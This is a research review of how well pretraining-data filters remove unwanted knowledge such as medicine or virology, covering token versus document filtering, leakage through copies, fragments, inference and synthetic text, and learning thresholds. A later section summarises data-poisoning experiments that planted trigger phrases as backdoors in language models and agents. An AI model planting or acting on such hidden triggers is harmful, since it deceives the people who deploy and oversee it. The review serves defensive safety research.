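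The researchers labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running this tool on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

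Rathi and Radford tried both forms of token-level filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text the model reads but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder.

Whenever a token filter and a document filter raised the error on medical text by the same amount, the token filter did less harm to predictions on biology text. The comparison covered many thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of a 521-million-parameter model.

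### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measure the strength of a filter by its "compute slowdown", the ratio *C* / *C*₀. Here *C* is the amount of computation used to train the filtered model, and *C*₀ is their estimate of the amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. If each filtered model had trained for a week, a suitably small unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered one on medical text after about a minute and a half on the same machines. Matching the document-filtered one would have taken less than six hours.

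These ratios make the differences in error look larger than they are. Error falls slowly as computation *C* grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−*α*) for some small *α*, so a slowdown of *S* multiplies the error by *S*^*α*. With an illustrative *α* of 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean 56% more error, and a slowdown of 30 would mean 19% more.

The larger figure, 7,000, is also less certain. Training compute for these models grows with about the square of their size, so the 61-million-parameter model used roughly 1/900 as much as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown falls outside that range and seems to depend on extending the baseline's curve to even smaller models. But 7,000 is too far above 30 for this uncertainty to change which method did better.

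Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved faster on medical text than the filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed viruses from the training data of protein models.

The two methods differed less on exams. The filtered models all scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a model can't score much below chance however little it knows. The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also named food, but with other bacteria, such as Salmonella. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

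### Why smaller cuts work better

Medical text is spread thinly across the corpus. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical.

If 50 tokens of a 1,000-token article about farming describe an infection, a document filter has to either discard the 950 useful tokens or keep the 50 medical ones. Lowering its threshold catches more articles like this, but discards far more ordinary text than medical text. A token filter can remove the 50 medical tokens and keep the rest.

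The document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own task, 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier, but it was the weaker filter. Among token classifiers that removed the same share of tokens, those with better test scores were better filters. Chen and colleagues found the reverse with their two-step filter. The most likely reason is that Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on documents from the corpus they were filtering, while Chen and colleagues used documents a model had written for the test.

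A developer may be able to get most of the benefit of token filtering without labeling individual tokens. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document and trained a classifier on those labels, the resulting filter was only slightly worse than one trained on token-level labels. This suggests that source labels could also be used to train a token filter, for example by treating every token in a medical journal as medical. However, Rathi and Radford's document labels came from a language model. Labels based only on the source would contain more errors, and label errors weakened their filters considerably.

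*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a partial check on the advantage of token filtering. It also removed medical content from educational web pages, then measured how much less probability the models assigned to the correct answers to test questions. The table shows the rise in error compared with an unfiltered baseline. A good filter raises error a lot for medicine and only a little for biology.

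| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

The token filter removed about twice as much medical ability as the document filter, even though it took fewer tokens out of the training data for the three smaller models (15% of the corpus, against 20%). But it also did about twice as much harm to ability in biology. With either filter, the error on medicine rose about three to four times as much as the error on biology, so the token filter was no more selective.

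This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal medical error. A document filter strong enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology more. Glarou and Jaggi tried only one strength of each filter at each size, so their results don't show whether it would have.

### Would a source filter have done worse?

No one seems to have published an experiment that filters the same text corpus by source and by content, removes the same amount each way, and compares the resulting models. Maiwald and colleagues came closest, working with proteins. They removed more of the target when they filtered by both label and content than when they filtered by label alone. For text, the evidence is only indirect.

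The final training stage in *Deep Ignorance* allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of filter. It contained 89.1 million documents, of which 31.1 million were academic papers from a single collection. The keyword filter removed about 8.3 million documents, mostly papers and web pages. Removing the collection of papers instead would have deleted at least 22.8 million documents that the keyword filter kept, and it would have left in every web page that the filter flagged. Removing only virology journals would be a fairer comparison, because the collection covers every field, but that would also have missed the web pages.

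Even the filter that required the classifier to be at least 50% confident deleted about 3.9 million documents from the web corpus. That corpus has no subject labels, so a developer could have removed those documents by source only with a list of the websites they came from, and making that list would have required reading the pages first.

Rathi and Radford's results also count against source filtering. If whole documents are too coarse a unit, whole websites should be coarser still.

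Source filters have an advantage where classifiers are weak. Blocking a site removes its pages in every language, while an English keyword list will miss a protocol written in Russian. Classifiers can also fail on tables of measurements, genetic sequences and badly scanned pages, which contain few of the words they rely on. If a database consists almost entirely of material the filter is meant to remove, blocking it would lose little harmless text and might remove more of that material than a classifier would.

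Content filters probably remove more target knowledge than source filters for the same loss of useful text, at least for subjects that people discuss all over the web. The advantage is likely to be large for medicine, which turns up in most documents, and smaller for specialised data found in only a few databases. A developer can also combine the two methods by blocking the sources densest in target knowledge and using a classifier on everything else.

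### What a filter removes by mistake

Filters can also remove harmless text in ways that affect some people more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) examined 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. They then ran seven filters on about half a million English documents from Common Crawl and counted the sentences naming real people that each filter removed. They grouped these people by gender and by Western or post-colonial background.

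The table shows the percentage of those sentences that four of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

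The word list and the profanity classifier removed a larger share of sentences about women than about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that women are the group most affected by filtering, but this is true only of the filters aimed at offensive language. The two quality filters removed far more text, and men lost more from those. Before any filtering, Western men made up about two-thirds of the people named and post-colonial women about 4%, so the same percentage loss leaves much less text about post-colonial women.

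None of these filters targeted dangerous knowledge, but filters that do could make the same kind of error. Keywords for pathogens will flag news from places with frequent epidemics more often than other news, and a model could end up knowing less about those places. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report a test for this. Stranisci and Hardmeier include website blocklists among their eight approaches but did not test one, so it is unclear whether filtering by source would be any fairer.

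### The same filters can serve censors

A filter that can remove virology from a model's training data can also be used to censor history, for example by removing accounts of a massacre. In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that filtering pretraining data is the most expensive way for a censor to control a model, because it requires training the model from scratch, but that it also changes the model most deeply. They think blocking keywords and domains is enough to remove particular facts or events, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier that can recognise it in different words. They cite the Anthropic experiment as a sign that such classifiers are becoming easier to build.

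Ball and Hackemann offer some evidence that this already happens. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering problematic information out of their training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Ball and Hackemann add that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training already reflects state control. In that case, the censorship happened before any developer collected the text, and nobody filtered the training data for this purpose.

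This is a reason for developers to disclose what they filter. It also favours source filters in one respect, because outsiders can check a blocklist more easily than a classifier. It is a weaker reason to stop research on filtering, and Ball and Hackemann do not ask for that. Governments that control publishers and AI companies can already censor training data with simple tools. They also face the same difficulty as safety teams, because a model may still infer a forbidden event from the remaining text.

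## How does removed knowledge reach the model through other text?

Leakage occurs when a model learns target knowledge from text that a filter left in, and it can happen in four ways. The remaining text may contain copies of the removed text, or a few sentences on the subject inside documents about something else. Several documents may each contain a clue to a fact that none of them states. Some of the remaining text may also have been generated by another language model that was given the removed source.

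### Copies at other addresses

A robots.txt opt-out applies only to the site that sets it, so reprints on other sites stay in the corpus. Fan and colleagues thought such reprints were one reason that dropping news publishers left test scores unchanged. Authors often object to the use of a work wherever it appears. To respect that objection, a developer has to find copies of the work by comparing texts instead of web addresses.

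The developer must then decide how similar two texts have to be to count as the same work. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They found 151,598 memorised sequences of 50 tokens this way. They deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

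The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Repeating the experiment with models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

This deletion was more thorough than a blocklist because it removed exact copies at every web address. But copies that differed by even one token stayed in. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences that the new model could still complete, and found near-copies of every one in the corpus. Many of these sequences came from templates, such as the sentences a genealogy site repeats for each surname. Others were stock definitions of terms like dyslexia or the Internet of Things.

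They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of *n* tokens with a memorised sequence. A filter with *n* = 10 misses a copy that changes every tenth token, because the longest shared run is nine tokens, even though 45 of the 50 tokens match. With *n* = 5, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But that filter deleted 31% of the corpus, compared with 1.6% at *n* = 10 and 0.05% for exact matches.

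The 40% figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary page. Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that a model had already memorised, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, reports that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. A research article with two or three copies online is less likely to survive removal. Instructions that people keep reposting with small changes could behave more like boilerplate.

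Altered copies can also reinforce one another. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a sequence in the training data, then measured how reliably a test could detect that the model had trained on it. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced about a third of the tokens in the copies, the score was 0.68, still higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy.

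A developer could train a model on altered copies of a text to hide that the model learned from it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of one short passage. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens in each version at random, and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters still learned to reproduce the original exactly. Such intensive training on one passage is unlikely to happen by accident, but the result means that a report of no matching text in the corpus does not rule out copying.

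All these experiments measured whether models could reproduce wording. A fact can survive much more rewriting than a sentence can, so a filter that matches wording will miss more copies of a fact than of a text.

### Fragments inside other documents

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on documents in English, but the model still learned some basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explains that some of these documents contained short passages of French. The language filter correctly classified the documents as English, since they were mostly in English, so the French passages stayed in the training data.

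Training works token by token, so a French sentence on an English page can teach the model much as it would on a French page, and may teach more if the page also translates it. Similarly, a news story that explains a technical term in one sentence may be more useful to a model than a research paper that assumes the reader knows the term.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on multilingual web pages with and without the documents that contain more than one language, which made up only 2% of the data. Removing these documents lowered translation quality from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Performance on other multilingual tasks changed little. Without the mixed documents, the models could still learn each language from its own pages, but they were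 much worse at matching words across languages.

Removing the right 2% of the data can remove more than half of an ability, at least by this measure, so a filter that misses those documents may leave most of the ability in place. A filter based on each site's main language would have trouble finding them, because they can appear on sites in any language.

Modern fragments in old books cause the same problem for models trained on historical text. Luo and colleagues, who trained TypewriterLM on text from before 1914, had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names, editors' credits and web addresses. They report that another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

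The fragments are harder to find when they resemble the text around them. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese model trained on 12,262 books meant to date from before 1840. Many available copies come from twentieth-century editions, which mix modern notes into the old text in the same style. The filter deleted suspicious paragraphs from 797 books, but one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Filtering whole books by date would not remove these notes, because the book's date was correct.

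Token-level filtering is meant to address this problem, but Rathi and Radford point out that with one version, loss masking, a model may still learn something about the unwanted tokens because it uses them to predict the words that follow. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder prevents this but makes the rest of the passage less coherent.

### Facts that no document states

A developer could remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to work it out. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on facts about five famous cities, with each city's name replaced by a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The training examples gave only distances and compass directions between a coded city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

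One distance only places City 50337 on a circle around Sydney, and London lies on almost the same circle as Paris. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. In this experiment, the model needed more than three examples because the researchers had added random errors to the distances. They also left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden city, so the model could not guess its location from being near London or Brussels.

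Each model trained on 5,045 examples per hidden city. The researchers then asked it which city each code stood for, without showing it any distances. The ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food for the hidden city, with the other options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%.

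The models seem to have worked out the cities during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. In another task, models trained on the results of coin flips, one flip at a time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave when asked about the coin.

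No source filter would stop this kind of learning, because each distance or coin flip is harmless by itself. But the experiment made the inference unusually easy. The models saw thousands of examples about the same few facts in a similar format, while the clues to a laboratory method would be scattered among unrelated documents. The models also did poorly at identifying two mathematical functions without names to tell them apart. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models at the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to be dangerous.

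That conclusion may no longer hold. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now several generations old. The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step. A model that can reason at length might recall several clues and combine them when answering, even if it had not combined them during training.

### Answers about authors the model never read about

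Research on unlearning provides another test of inference. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model cannot have read about them elsewhere. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors. This copy, the retained model, shows how a model should behave after perfect forgetting.

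In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the retained model still revealed information about the missing authors. They used 400 questions from TOFU and indirect versions that left out details such as the author's name. GPT-4o judged whether each response revealed the information the model was supposed to lack.

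| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Never trained on the missing authors | 23.75% | 3.60% |

For both kinds of question, the retained model revealed information roughly a quarter as often as the model trained on everything. Kim and colleagues attribute this to biases in the data, which let a model infer details about authors who weren't in its training data. One question was how an author's home city, Baku, inspired his writing. The benchmark's answer is that he drew on the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retained model's answer was that his works reflect the city's "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere".

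This example suggests that 23.75% is too high. Kim and colleagues meant to count only specific information that nobody could guess from the question, but many people would guess that a writer found his city's history and culture inspiring. The judge seems to have counted some vague resemblances as leaks.

More arbitrary details are harder to infer. In *SHRED*, a paper on unlearning, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) prompted a retained model for the birth date of another of TOFU's invented authors. The correct answer was June 9, 1951, but the model's output was August 12, 1971.

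### Text from models that read the source

A developer might drop a journal from its next model's training data but add explanations written by its previous model, which was trained on the journal. Those explanations may restate the journal's findings. A blocklist would miss them because they did not come from the journal's website, and a search for copied passages would miss them because the wording is different. This could easily happen, since OpenAI lists synthetic text from its earlier models among the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

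The clearest examples again come from historical models, where modern information is easy to recognise. Levine and colleagues, who trained talkie on text from before 1931, found that AI transcribed scanned pages more accurately than conventional software but sometimes inserted modern facts. The transcription system had learned those facts from its own training data, so talkie could still learn about events after 1930 from a book published before 1931.

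Modern models can also influence a historical model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues trained talkie to produce responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and later trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of talkie picked up the style of a modern online list during the rating stage. This was a change of style rather than a leak of facts, but it happened even though the rating model had not written any of the responses.

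Luo and colleagues went further to keep modern text out of fine-tuning. They argue that a modern model's choice of words will still reflect modern usage even when it is asked to write in an old style. Each response in their fine-tuning data could therefore use only words from a source passage written before 1914 and a short list of function words such as "the". A program rejected responses that broke this rule.

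Luo and colleagues still needed questions to go with the responses. Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000, and human reviewers checked them for modern knowledge. The team then fine-tuned their historical model on these examples so that it could write questions itself, and kept 287,860 of the resulting pairs. A modern model helped choose which pairs to keep, so some modern influence remained.

A developer who wants to keep virology out of a model could likewise generate synthetic data only with models trained on the filtered corpus. The developer could still use a stronger model to sort documents, as long as its writing stayed out of the training data. The classical Chinese project had Claude label books by date and added none of Claude's text to the corpus.

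None of these historical projects measured how much factual knowledge passes from one model to another through synthetic text. Models can also pass on behavioural traits through text that has no visible connection to those traits, which would be even harder for a filter to detect.

### When the test does not match the removed text

Even without leakage, a filtered model may still get a high score on the target domain because the test asks about things that the removed text never taught. Hu and colleagues investigated this problem in WMDP, a test that covers weapons and cyberattacks and comes with collections of documents for researchers to use in unlearning. Researchers often assume that if a model forgets these documents, its score should fall towards chance.

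Hu and colleagues searched the matching collection for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. By this measure, the documents did not mention the answers to more than half the cybersecurity questions.

Many of the matches were also accidental. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found only one in which the document helped with the answer. That document showed how to set up a listener in the hacking tool Empire, and the question was about a different type of listener in the same tool. In another match, the answer involved a "special" character in a password, while the document used "specially" in a passage about attacking a phone's memory. In a third, the matching word was "address", which meant a location in memory in the question and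 a network identifier in the document.

From this sample, Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents teach the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. But multiplying 46.1% by one in five gives about 9%, and with a sample of only five, the share of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 70%. The researchers did not inspect any biology matches this way, so the 92.9% may also be much too high. However, the search ignored short words and synonyms, so it could have missed some answers that the documents teach.

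Even a perfect filter can look weak if few of the test questions depend on the removed text. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the unfiltered model gets 600 right. If the removed text taught the answers to 150 of the 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would probably get about 90 of those 150 right, while a model that had never read the text would get about 38 right by guessing. Filtering would therefore lower the total score only from 60% to 55%, even if none of the removed knowledge reached the model through other text. If the text had taught the answers to 461 questions, the score would fall to 44%.

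A mismatch between test questions and training data can also make a filter look more damaging than it is. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. The modern model did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

### Telling leakage from a poor match

Researchers can separate these explanations by sorting the test questions by where their answers appear. For each question, they would search both the removed and the retained text for a passage that supports the answer. Keyword search could find candidates, but someone would have to check that they answer the question.

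| Removed text supports the answer | Retained text supports the answer | Likely reason a filtered model gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Leakage through a copy, a fragment or synthetic text |
| Yes | No | Inference, a lucky guess or a passage the search missed |
| No | Yes | The test covers knowledge from outside the removed text |
| No | No | Inference, a lucky guess or a passage the search missed |

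Only the questions in the first two rows test whether the filter removed what it was supposed to. The researchers should compare the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline on those questions alone. If both models do equally well, the removed text probably made little difference because the filtered model could learn or infer the answers without it.

Invented facts avoid the problem of mismatch, because researchers know exactly which text contains them. But they rule out most leakage, since nobody has copied or discussed them elsewhere. Two benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used show the difference. In Hubble, the full model reproduced a set of planted documents perfectly (a score of 1.000), while a model trained from scratch without them scored 0.119. In a test about the Harry Potter novels, a model given extra training on them scored 0.594, and one without that training still scored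 0.289. The second model had probably learned about Harry Potter during its original pretraining, either from the novels or from other pages about them.

Another approach is to put the suspected source back and see whether the score changes. Alex Liu used this to check a test of the classical Chinese model. The test text was a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled after 1911. Liu divided the model's prediction error on each part of the text by that of a modern model. This ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%.

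The ratio had already begun to climb before 1840, so its rise does not by itself show that the cutoff worked. The history draws heavily on official court records, and the records in the training data ended in 1820. Officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856, so the date filter had excluded them. Alex Liu trained two smaller models, one with the later court records and one without, and the rise was 16% with them and 33% without. The two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records began. The test was measuring which sources were in the training data rather than whether the model had learned anything written after 1840.

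The test also missed real leaks. Alex Liu searched the corpus for signs of later text that the filter had not checked for, and found at least four whole books that seemed to date from after 1840, plus 14 dates from the 1840s in 11 other books. Searching for the terms that the filter did use was much less informative. One late emperor's reign name went from 2,633 appearances in an earlier version of the corpus to none, but only because the filter had deleted every paragraph that contained it.

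## How much leftover text is enough to teach the model?

In the earlier example, dropping one source removed 600 of the 1,000 target documents. The model might learn most of the field from the remaining 400 or almost none of it, depending on how often each fact appears in them, how many ways it is worded, how large the model is and what else it trains on.

### Repetition and rewording

Researchers often study how much text is enough by training models on invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each person, such as birth date and employer. They trained a small model on the biographies, fine-tuned it to answer questions about half the people, and asked it about the other half.

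When each person had only one biography, the model memorised the text but usually could not answer questions about it. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives an accuracy of 9.7%. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in shuffled order. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal signals and found that training on varied biographies had linked the facts to the person's name, whereas training on a single wording had spread them across the other words of the biography, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve them.

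By this evidence, ten copies of one protocol could teach a model less usable knowledge than a few independent explanations. But the same experiments suggest that leaving only one wording of a fact is weak protection. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for the people who still had one. Ordinary biology text describes similar facts in many ways, so it might make a rarely stated fact about a pathogen easier to retrieve. Accuracy also reached 86.6% with one biography per person when pretraining included the questions and answers about half the people, and web text contains many questions and answers.

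How much a model learns also depends on how often it encounters each fact. The models in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after encountering each fact 1,000 times, in any wording, and about 1 bit after 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

A large model has ample capacity to store the leftover text. If the 400 documents held 100 facts each, at 10 bits per fact, they would contain 400,000 bits. At 1 bit per parameter, storing them would take 400,000 of the model's billions of parameters.

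However, the rest of the corpus also takes up that room. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures to each fact. Even at 300 exposures, it was a third of what 100 exposures had achieved without junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A fact that appears in only a handful of leftover documents has far fewer exposures than the facts in these experiments, although larger models may need fewer.

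### Sudden thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a small change in the training mixture can take a model from learning almost none of a set of facts to learning most of them. They mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing about 1.28 million people when their biographies made up 30% of its training data, but recalled about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

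Longer training did not make up for a low share. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose a model with capacity *M* has an error on web text of *C* + *A* *M*^(−*α*). Giving it slightly more capacity for web text lowers that error at a rate of *αA* *M*^(−*α*−1). Using the same capacity for a fact that makes up a share *f* of the training data lowers the total error at a rate of *f*. When facts are a small part of the mixture, the model gains by storing one only if *f* is above a threshold of roughly

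*f*\* = *αA* / *M*^(*α*+1).

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. In the experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact fell in proportion to *M*^(−1.152), where *M* is model size. This is close to the theory's predicted exponent of −1.283. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

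If a developer trains a larger model on a larger corpus and the filter misses the same proportion of target text, each leftover fact keeps its share of the corpus, but the larger model needs a smaller share to learn it. If the number of leftover documents stays fixed while model and corpus both grow tenfold, each fact's share falls tenfold, but the share needed to learn it falls slightly more. Under this pattern, the number of appearances needed would fall by only about 30%. A small trial model could easily show no sign of learning from leftover text that a large model would learn from.

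The form of the leftover text also matters. Gu and colleagues added short entries giving a name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, keeping the set's total share of training fixed. When the entries added 10% to the length of the biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. A table or study notes left in the corpus could therefore teach more per token than a long research paper. This is a problem for a filter that drops journals but keeps sites where students post their notes.

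These thresholds come from facts unrelated to the web text around them, and the theory assumes the two share no information. A fact about a virus is related to much of ordinary biology, which could make it easier to learn. Gu and colleagues also expect more gradual changes in real collections, because different facts have different thresholds. They still found the same general pattern in three families of published models, where larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects.

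### Why 250 poisoned documents can be enough

Data poisoning experiments seem to show that a few hundred documents are enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data to give models a hidden behaviour. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its prompt and writes normally otherwise.

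Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attack using 100 planted documents failed, but one using 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference.

Even 400 leftover documents may not be enough to teach a field. The 250 planted documents all taught the same simple association, whereas if 400 leftover documents each stated ten facts from a field of 2,000, each fact would appear only twice on average. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger phrase, so clean documents did not teach the model to continue it differently. The attackers designed every planted document to teach one behaviour, while leftover documents may mention the target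 knowledge only in passing.

More complicated behaviours seem harder to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested planted behaviours in AI agents. The trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when poisoned text made up 0.01% of the corpus, about 60 times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more complex behaviours.

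Poisoning is a closer comparison when the leftover documents all repeat the same thing. Several hundred reposts of one short recipe would resemble the planted documents more than 400 papers on different viruses would. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred consistent examples can still affect a model trained on a huge amount of clean text, so a developer should not judge leftover text only by its percentage of the corpus.

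### Random errors and lower thresholds

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests how errors in a filter affect what a model learns. The labels from Rathi and Radford's best classifier for medical tokens differed from their reference labels about 11% of the time. They made the classifier less accurate by flipping some of its decisions at random, which left some medical tokens in the text and removed some harmless ones. Flipping one decision in ten would raise the error rate to about 19%. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text.

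A small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. Further errors did less damage because the filter was already less effective. A filter with 95% recall can therefore be much worse than one with 99%, because it leaves five times as much target text in the data.

A developer with a poor classifier can still catch more of the unwanted text by lowering the classifier's threshold, but the filter will then also remove more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that, with large enough models, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical ability and keeping other abilities. But it also made the models worse at everything, including non-medical text.

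Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the target text but leaves some of the harmless text, and large models can learn a subject from less text. This fits the threshold experiments. If a filter removes half of general biology and 99% of virology, the model may still see common biology facts often enough to learn them, but not common virology facts. However, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

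A source filter has no such threshold to lower, so a developer who wants to remove more target text can only block more sources, each of which may hold mostly harmless text. Its errors also cluster by source. When it misses a forum, all of that forum's passages stay in the training data intact, with every mention of the facts discussed there. A filter that missed 10% of target text at random would remove about 90% of each fact's appearances. Assuming random errors may therefore understate the risk from a source filter with the same recall.

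### Learning from shuffled words

Even badly damaged text can be useful for training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) started with 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then added other web pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse. But a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, unless they outnumbered the intact text eight to one. Mohri and colleagues expect that, with more training, the larger model would have done better with the shuffled pages even at that ratio.

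Shuffled text still seems to show which words occur together. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", "France" and "Paris" are still close together. Leftover fragments could teach a model associations in the same way, even if they are badly scanned or contain no complete sentence. A large model may also learn to separate junk from normal text, so a developer can't rely on junk to keep the model from learning from the leftovers.

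But the experiment does not show that fragments can teach a dangerous procedure. Mohri and colleagues measured average prediction error on general web and educational text, not recall of particular facts. They also trained their models on a small corpus many times over, which made any new text more valuable. Shuffling a laboratory protocol would destroy the order of the steps and the link between each quantity and its ingredient, so a model might learn that two chemicals are used together without learning what to do with them.

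Their conclusion that the best filter is no filter is about quality filters. It is not a reason to keep text that a developer doesn't want the model to learn from. If anything, it suggests that text a quality filter would have removed should be checked for safety too.

### Sending target text to weights that developers can delete

Gradient routing is a way to deal with target text that a filter misses. The developer keeps the target text in the corpus but sets aside a small part of the model to learn from it, then deletes that part after training. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

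SGTM treats training text in three ways, depending on its label.

| Text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Only the set-aside weights |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | All except the set-aside weights | All except the set-aside weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

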